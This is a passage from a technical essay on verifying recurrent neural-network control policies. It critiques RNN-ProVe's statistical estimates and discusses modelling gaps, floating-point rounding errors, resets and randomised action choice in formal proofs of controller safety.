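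The classifier's training data has two weaknesses. Hidden vectors recorded early in training come from an earlier version of the network, and the finished network would turn the same history into a different vector. Replaying the stored histories through the finished network would fix this. The second weakness is harder to avoid because runs can show that a hidden vector is feasible but never that it is infeasible. The negative examples therefore rest on an assumption, and a test set built the same way will not reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

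### How many samples it takes

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With N independent samples, the observed share differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). To keep this probability below δ, one needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

RNN-ProVe adds up three errors: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty about that rate, and the sampling error of the violating share. Marzari and Marchesini work through a case with 99.9% confidence and a total error of 5 percentage points. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of its test cases uses up one point, and they allot two points to each of the other errors. They also split the permitted failure probability of 0.001 equally, so each part needs

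N ≥ ln(2/0.0005) / (2 · 0.02²) = 8.294 / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368

This requires 10,368 test cases for the classifier and 10,368 accepted hidden vectors for the policy. (The printed calculation uses ln(2000) instead of ln(4000), but its result, 10,362, is nearly right.) In the navigation tasks, the classifier accepts only about one draw in eight, so collecting the accepted vectors would take about 82,000 draws.

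Halving the sampling error requires four times as many samples. To reduce it to 0.01 percentage points, RNN-ProVe would need about 415 million accepted vectors. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations are a weakness of the method.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, would give a better estimate than Hoeffding's bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend it for probabilities in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, and advise against Hoeffding's bound. For 95% confidence and an error of one percentage point, Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 samples and Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701. The gain is largest when the violation rate is near zero. If none of 10,368 samples shows a violation, the rate is below 0.08% with 99.95% confidence using Clopper-Pearson, but only below 2% using Hoeffding's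 bound.

### Results on grids and boxes

In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles in about a fifth of the cells. It sees only the neighbouring cells, and an action is bad if it leads to a collision. In BoxPushing, two agents have to push a large box together. Each sees only the cell in front of it, and both are required to push when they stand in front of the box. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per task, all with GRU layers.

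RNN-ProVe was compared with two alternatives. One adapts an existing verifier based on linear bounds to measure volume, and uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe to exclude infeasible vectors. The other samples the box at random without a classifier.

| Task | GRU units | Linear bounds with classifier | Random sampling, no classifier | RNN-ProVe, with stated error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
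| Navigation 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 in 0.03 s |
| Navigation 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 in 0.02 s |
| Navigation 16 × 16 | 12 | over 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 in 0.02 s |
| BoxPushing 10 × 10 | 16 | not run | not run | 1.18% ± 1.76 in 0.02 s |
| BoxPushing 20 × 20 | 32 | not run | not run | 1.73% ± 2.12 in 0.05 s |

Without the classifier, the estimate for the 4 × 4 grid is about 17 times too high. This grid is small enough to determine feasibility exactly, and with exact feasibility the linear-bound method gives 1.44%, almost the same as with the learned classifier. RNN-ProVe can also make a separate estimate for each cell. On the 8 × 8 grid, this showed which positions near obstacles lead to bad actions, even though the policies had trained well.

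The run times are less impressive than they look, because a few hundredths of a second can't include training the classifier, which took up to 2,000 passes through the data in the settings tried. In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimate. Marzari and Marchesini describe the 16 × 16 rate as below 1%, but their bound supports only a rate of at most 3.4%.

The BoxPushing counts also look wrong. A million draws should yield about ten times as many accepted vectors as 100,000, but the number only doubles in both tasks. The larger runs may have used 200,000 draws.

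### A gap in the error bound

A classifier with a 1% error rate can shift RNN-ProVe's result by more than one percentage point, although the proof of the bound assumes it cannot. The assumption holds for shares of the whole box, but RNN-ProVe reports a share of the accepted vectors, and the same errors make up a larger fraction of this smaller set. In the water-level example, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the square, all of it violating, which brings the accepted region to 20% of the square. The reported share is then 5%, when the true share is zero.

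Dividing the classifier's part of the error by the accepted fraction corrects the bound, provided the classifier is as accurate on random draws as on its test cases. The bound on the total error then rises from 1.0 to about 4.5 points on the 4 × 4 grid, and from 2.6 to about 17 on the 16 × 16 grid. The close match with the exact feasibility check suggests that the real error on the 4 × 4 grid is far smaller than the bound, but the larger grids have no such check.

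### Finding one violation is easier than counting them all

The #P-hardness result is a good reason to estimate a volume instead of computing it exactly, but it is still worth checking whether any violation exists, which is a different and easier question. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that this yes-or-no question is NP-complete for feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units.

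*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks that repeatedly process their own output, like a recurrent network that receives no new observations. Deciding whether such a network reaches a given region within T steps is NP-complete if difficulty is measured against T itself, and NEXP-complete, which is much harder, if it is measured against the number of digits in T. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. These results hold even for networks with only four units per layer. A check of ten or twenty steps falls under the NP-complete case, the easiest of the three.

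The exact counter in the 2023 study by Marzari and colleagues produces a single count from many yes-or-no checks. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point. If the region contains both, the counter splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, counting took more than three hours, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

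Sampling can't determine whether a violation exists unless it draws a feasible one. An estimate of 0.5% with an error of one percentage point is compatible with a rate of zero.

The best reply is that no known method answers even the easier question exactly for the policies in these experiments, which use GRUs. Bournez and colleagues show that a bounded check with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks of tanh or sigmoid units, but a GRU also multiplies unknowns together. The survey by Marzari and colleagues notes that standard methods cannot tell feasible hidden states from infeasible ones. Unrolling avoids this problem for short runs but requires a formula for the environment, while RNN-ProVe needs only a simulator.

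### A share of volume is not a frequency

The percentage that Marzari and Marchesini describe as a likelihood equals the probability of a bad action only if the hidden vectors that occur are spread evenly over the feasible volume.

Suppose the policy acts badly for memories in a region that makes up 1% of this volume, and half of all visits to the state happen with a memory in that region. RNN-ProVe reports a rate of 1%, but the real rate is 50%. It can also overestimate the rate. If the bad region fills half the volume but is never visited, RNN-ProVe reports 50% when the real rate is zero. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that measuring violations by counting them is the special case of a probability in which all inputs are equally likely.

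The volume also depends on how the network stores its memory. If one network stores a quantity v between 0 and 1 and acts badly when v is below 0.5, the violating share is 50%. Another network could store v³ and act the same way, but its violating share would be 12.5%, because 0.5³ = 0.125.

In tasks with finitely many observations, runs of limited length have finitely many histories, and each history produces one hidden vector. The feasible vectors are therefore isolated points with no volume. Since the classifier accepts about an eighth of the box in the navigation tasks, it must be accepting neighbourhoods around the recorded points, and the reported share applies to those neighbourhoods rather than to the feasible vectors themselves.

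Measuring volume has some advantages over measuring visit frequencies, which can change between the simulator and the real system and give little weight to problems in rarely visited states. Visit frequencies can also take many runs to measure. If the policy reaches a state in only one run out of 1,000, collecting 10,368 visits takes about 10 million runs, whereas RNN-ProVe can draw as many memories for that state as needed. Marzari and Marchesini suggest using the percentage to indicate how sensitive the policy is to its history. That is reasonable, but "share" would describe the percentage better than "likelihood".

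A designer can estimate the frequency directly by running the whole system and counting how often a remembered history leads to a bad action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version of this called Deep Statistical Model Checking, in which a trained network picks the actions in an executable model of the task. Every memory that occurs in such a run is feasible, so the method needs no classifier. RNN-ProVe already records runs, so its users have the necessary simulator.

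Besides sampling and yes-or-no proofs, a third option is to compute guaranteed bounds on the failure probability for a given input distribution. Boetius and colleagues do this by splitting a network's input space into boxes, proving some of them entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up their probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compute such bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Nobody can write down the distribution of a trained network's hidden vectors, but one could unroll the network and use the distribution of starting states and sensor noise as the input. This would suit only short runs, because each step adds inputs. On one benchmark, Boetius and colleagues' method solved the seven-input version in under half an hour but did not finish the eight-input version in an hour.

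### Changed conditions and adversaries

The classifier learns from training histories which memories are feasible. If someone moves an obstacle or a sensor becomes noisier, new histories become possible, and the classifier may reject the memories they produce. The 99% confidence level does not cover these changes, because it applies only to new samples from the same source as the test data.

An adversary is a more serious problem, because someone who can influence the observations will try to produce the memories that lead to a bad action. A violating share of 0.79% may then be enough for the policy to fail every time. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists adversarial settings, mismatched environment models and rare events over long runs among the open problems.

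Worst-case proofs also depend on their assumptions, such as the constant bias of the robot's beacon. Sampling can adapt quickly, since one can record new runs, retrain the classifier and repeat the estimate, but only once somebody knows what has changed. A solver can leave the disturbance unknown within stated limits, and an "unsatisfiable" result then covers every disturbance within them, including the one an adversary would choose. A designer facing an adversary needs this guarantee, where it is obtainable. A percentage is more useful for ranking flawed policies or deciding where to retrain.

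### Running both on the same small policies

Comparisons on feedforward networks show that sampling is not always the cheaper option. Boetius and colleagues compared three methods on collision-avoidance networks:

| Network | Exact rate | Certain bounds after 10 s | Certain bounds after 1 hour | Sampled upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
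| N4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

For two of the three networks, the certain method had a tighter upper bound after ten seconds than the sampling method had after about a minute.

For recurrent policies, the 4 × 4 navigation task comes closest to such a comparison. But every figure there measures volume under training conditions, so we can't tell from their agreement whether volume predicts frequency or whether the estimate holds when those conditions change.

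A better experiment would use small recurrent policies with ReLU units, which exact solvers can handle, on the same grid. With four moves per step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 move sequences of ten steps, about as many as the samples in RNN-ProVe's larger runs. Running the network on all of them would produce every feasible memory up to that length. For each policy, one could then compare RNN-ProVe's percentage with the actual frequency of bad actions under a stated amount of noise, and with a solver's result on the unrolled network. One would then move an obstacle, or let an adversary alter some observations, and repeat the comparison without retraining the classifier.

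If RNN-ProVe ranks the policies in the same order as the real frequencies, both before and after the change, its percentages are a useful guide even when they are inaccurate. If it reports almost zero for policies where the solver can find a collision with an obstacle, a low percentage should not count as evidence of safety.

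## What a proof about the encoding says about the deployed controller

A solver's verdict applies only to the formulas it received. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring all executions of a model. This cannot detect a difference between the model and the machine. The formulas contain assumptions about how the environment behaves, how the processor does arithmetic, what the surrounding program keeps in memory and how the controller turns scores into an action. An error in any of these assumptions can invalidate the verdict for the deployed controller.

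### Formulas that allow too much or too little

For a safety property, the effect of a modelling error depends on whether the formulas add behaviour or leave it out.

| The formulas | If the solver finds no violation | If the solver finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| include all real behaviour and more | the proof holds | it may be spurious |
| omit real behaviour and add none | the proof may be false | it is real |
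| omit some and add some | the proof may be false | it may be spurious |

Suppose the water tank's pump sometimes surges and raises the level by 2 instead of 1. If the successor constraint allows only a rise of 1, the solver proves that the level never exceeds 8, but a surge at level 7 takes the real tank to 9. If the constraint allows both rises but the real pump never surges, the solver reports an overflow that cannot happen. Many mistakes belong in the last row because the formula both lacks real steps and contains false ones. For example, if the pump always raises the level by 1.1 and the formula has 1, neither a proof of safety nor a reported overflow can be relied on for the real tank.

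The usual precaution is an error term. In *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which deals with memoryless neural controllers, a step of length δ can end in any state of the form

x′ = x + δ·(F(x) + u(x) + ε)

Here F describes the physics, u is the controller's output and ε is any error from a set E fixed in advance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a similar set of permitted disturbances. A larger E covers more of what the real system might do but also produces more spurious violations. The solver can't determine whether E is large enough, because that requires measuring the real system.

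*Closing the Loop* specifies the unsafe states at each time step, so a run can cross an unsafe region between two steps without violating the property. For example, a robot that moves one unit per step could pass through a wall half a unit thick. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) avoids this by enclosing all the states the system passes through during each control interval.

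An environment's written specification and its simulator can disagree. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of single-lane highway driving is free of collisions for trips of any length. They also found inconsistencies between the case study's written specification and its simulator, highway-env. After trying to fix these, they found numerous counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the training environment. A proof about the written specification would not have covered the simulator or driving on a real road.

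### Straight lines in place of curves

Simulators of moving objects use sines and cosines, which verifiers usually replace with piecewise-linear functions. Suppose a pendulum leans by θ radians, with θ between 0 and 0.5, and gravity pulls it over with a force of sin θ. If the formula replaces sin θ with the line 0.9588·θ, the pull is correct at both ends of this range but up to 0.008 too low in between. Suppose the controller can push back with a force of at most 0.28. At θ = 0.288 the pull in the formula is 0.276, so the controller can right the pendulum. The true pull is 0.284, which is more than the controller can counter, so the real pendulum falls.

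An enclosure replaces the equation for the pull s with two inequalities:

0.9588·θ ≤ s ≤ 0.9588·θ + 0.008

The solver can now choose s = 0.284 and find the fall. Since the true pull always satisfies these inequalities, a proof based on them also holds for the sine. A plain approximation still omits the true value no matter how short its line segments are, although shorter segments make the gap smaller.

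Hosseini and colleagues use piecewise-linear approximations of Gymnasium's Cart Pole, Pendulum and Lunar Lander environments. They describe neither a bound on the approximation error nor a constraint that encloses it, so their proofs do not carry over to the original environments.

The Cart Pole proofs for the two-layer policy have a more basic problem, which is that the reported results don't fit the published description of the encoding. For the angle bound π/40, Hosseini and colleagues report success with the maximal search, which starts from every joint state and follows it for at most nine steps. They let the cart's position range from −4.8 to 4.8, so these states include a cart at rest at 4.8, but the property requires the cart to be within 1 unit of the centre. Nine steps of the Gymnasium simulator last 0.18 seconds, and a cart at rest moves less than 0.2 units in that time, so the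 search could not have succeeded on the real Cart Pole. For the bound π/10, the minimal search closed after two steps, although every action pushes the cart and one that starts at rest in the centre should have moved by then. The encoded environment, its range of states or the closure test must therefore differ from the description, and until somebody resolves this, the results are weak evidence about Cart Pole itself.

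The proofs also cover only one starting position, with the cart exactly in the centre and the pole upright. Gymnasium draws small random starting values, so an episode can start from a position the proofs do not cover.

### Rounding in the deployed network

SMT and MILP formulas usually treat numbers as exact, but a deployed network typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and the processor rounds after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

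In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such differences can make proofs false. They studied robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. They found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's verdict that a network was robust. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

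*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that even a verifier with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness can fail in this way. For normally trained image classifiers, the failures were harmless. They involved input changes of at most about two millionths, and a search at the usual sizes of change found none. Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, but in floating point they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, so accuracy tests would not reveal that somebody had tampered with the weights. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.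 For a similarly altered network on the harder CIFAR-10 images, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

One remedy is to encode the deployed arithmetic bit by bit. Mistry, Saha and Biswas do this in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* for networks that run on processors with only integer arithmetic. Another is to give the network's C code to a general software verifier. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks with known answers, including 296 properties of reinforcement learning controllers and 80 of small recurrent networks that run for one to four steps. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

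The study's results on counterexamples are more encouraging. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic had reported violations for 208 properties, and Manino and colleagues reran those violations in C. All the violations disappeared for only two properties, neither of which concerned a reinforcement learning controller. No comparable check exists for the properties reported safe, so they had to trust the original verdicts.

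A verifier also rounds in its own calculations. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the exact result lies between them. Its proofs are therefore correct for a network with exact arithmetic, but they do not account for rounding in the deployed network.

Murray's own remedy covers both. It bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs for any input in the permitted range, and certifies an answer only if its score leads by enough that this error could not change the answer. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. In the mode that also measures the network's rounding errors before deployment, it kept at least 98.3% of the accuracy certified under exact arithmetic on four of five models, and 76.6% on the fifth. It applies only to feedforward networks whose activation functions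 add no rounding error, which includes ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh, so it cannot yet handle an LSTM or GRU policy. It also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised hardware does not follow. As Murray notes, *No Soundness in the Real World* planted backdoors that respond to the order of additions or the precision of the hardware.

### Rounding errors that memory carries forward

In a memoryless network, the rounding error from one decision has no direct effect on the next. A recurrent network stores the error and uses it again. Suppose the memory follows h′ = k·h + o and each update adds a new error of at most η. After n steps, the total error is at most

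η·(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

Rounding a value between 1 and 2 once in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which we can use as η. With k = 0.5, old errors fade and the total stays below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With k = 1, as for the robot that adds its moves to a beacon reading, old errors don't fade, and the total can reach 0.06 after a million steps. With k = 1.1, the bound is 0.008 after 100 steps and almost 1 after 150.

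Errors can grow even if the memory itself stays between 0 and 1. Consider this update, which takes two ReLU units:

h′ = 2·ReLU(h) − 4·ReLU(h − 0.5)

Suppose a controller stores a number h in memory, and each step doubles h if it is at most 0.5 and replaces it with 2 − 2h otherwise. If h starts at 2/3, it stays there, because 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, and a solver can prove this with the invariant h = 2/3. A 32-bit program cannot store 2/3 exactly, so it starts with a number about 2 × 10⁻⁸ too large, and every step doubles the error. After 23 steps h is 0.5, then 1, then 0 from then on. If the controller brakes whenever h is above 0.6, the proof implies that it brakes forever, but the deployed program never brakes after step 24. A trained network is unlikely to learn exactly this update, but any ReLU network that amplifies small differences can behave similarly.

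Small errors matter most when two actions have nearly equal scores. If rounding makes the deployed controller turn left where the encoded one turns right, their environment states differ from then on by the effect of a whole action.

A verifier can enclose rounding errors in bounds, just as it encloses curves. The memory-update constraint allows h′ to differ from the exact result by up to η, and the action constraint allows every action whose score is so close to the top score that rounding could reverse their order. If the error bounds are valid, a proof from these constraints also holds for the controller when it runs with rounding.

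Allowing for rounding error in the formula can make some properties impossible to prove for unlimited time. In exact arithmetic, the two-number memory that rotates around a circle of radius 1 stays on the circle, so its first entry is always below 1.1. If the formula allows a new error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each entry at each step, the memory can drift outward without limit. The proof then covers only about the first million steps, which may still be enough in practice.

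### Resets, normalisation and delays

The program around the network may have its own memory, which the formulas have to include. For example, Aurora's latency ratio depends on the lowest delay so far.

Resets are easy to get wrong. In training, the simulator resets the tank and the controller together, so every run starts at (5, fill). Suppose the real controller restarts after a power cut. The restart sets m to "fill" but leaves the water where it is. If this happens at level 8, the system is at (8, fill), and the next cycle raises the level to 9. This is the pair that was impossible in the earlier proof. The proof was correct for its formulas, but they contained no restarts. The missing step is

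x′ = x ∧ m′ = fill

Once the designer adds the restart as an alternative to the normal step, the solver finds that (8, drain) can lead to (8, fill), which is outside the invariant. A safer restart reads the sensor first and sets m to "drain" if the reading is high and to "fill" otherwise. With this rule, the original invariant holds again.

The reverse mistake occurs when the program keeps the last hidden vector between runs but the formula resets it to zero. The formula then omits some of the controller's real starting states, so a property proved from it may not hold for the controller. Hosseini and colleagues define the initial memory as a set of vectors, so their method could include those left by earlier runs, although a larger set makes a proof harder to find.

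Many training programs also normalise observations by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. If these stay fixed after training, the formula only needs two constants. Suppose the tank's level has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At level 8, the network receives (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. If the designer forgets the normalisation and gives the network 8, the solver analyses how the controller would react to a level of 21.

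If the statistics keep changing after deployment, they are memory variables. The mean μ of n observations follows

μ′ = μ + (o′ − μ)/(n + 1)

When the verifier unrolls a run from a known start, n is known at each step, so this update is linear, but dividing by a changing standard deviation is nonlinear. It is simpler to freeze the statistics before verifying the controller.

An action delay adds a variable p for the waiting command. The environment responds to p, and the controller's new action becomes p′. With a delay of one cycle, the tank rises to level 9, as in the earlier version that acts on its old memory. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* similarly handles an action that stays constant between two decisions by adding it to the state and setting its rate of change to zero. If the delay varies, the formula can allow any delay within stated limits. Prebet and colleagues' guarantees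 also hold for a reaction time that changes during the trip.

### Policies that choose at random

Many trained policies give each action a probability and sample one. An ordinary SMT formula has no built-in way to represent probability, so the designer has to decide which actions the formula allows.

Encoding only the policy's most likely action is unsafe unless the deployed program also always takes that action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) compared always taking the most likely action with sampling actions according to the policy's probabilities. They used a policy that plays Crazy Climber, a game with falling obstacles. The policy never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but eventually collides with probability 1 if it samples. This doesn't necessarily mean that it plays badly, because with no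 time limit, even a tiny recurring risk eventually leads to a collision.

A formula that allows every action of nonzero probability includes all these runs, so a safety proof covers the random policy. However, most such policies compute their probabilities with a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. The action constraint then excludes nothing, and the solver is checking whether the environment is safe under any behaviour. In all three of Gross and Spieker's environments, the random policy could reach exactly as many states as arbitrary actions could. In Crazy Climber this was 40,960 states, compared with 8,192 when the policy took only its most likely actions.

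A designer can avoid this by changing the deployed program so that it never draws an action less than 1% as likely as the top one. Under a softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so the rule is linear. Action i is allowed if

qᵢ ≥ qⱼ − ln 100 for every other action j

If the recurrent network also receives its last action as an input, the memory-update constraint must use the same action as the successor constraint. Otherwise the solver can choose one action for the environment transition and a different one for the memory update.

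A violation found this way may be extremely unlikely, and the solver does not report its probability. The replacement can be far too pessimistic for requirements to reach a goal eventually. Suppose a policy steps toward the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits. It reaches the goal with probability 1, but the solver can return a run in which it waits forever.

Gross and Spieker therefore restore the action probabilities. They collect every state that actions of nonzero probability can reach, weight each action by its probability, and use Storm to compute the result. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the policy succeeds with probability 0.7, while the best choice of actions would succeed with probability 1. The method requires finitely many states and a memoryless policy. For a recurrent policy, each state would also have to include the hidden vector, and different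 histories can produce so many vectors that listing them is practical only for short runs or small problems. Otherwise, the designer has to extract and deploy a finite-state controller or accept a statistical estimate.
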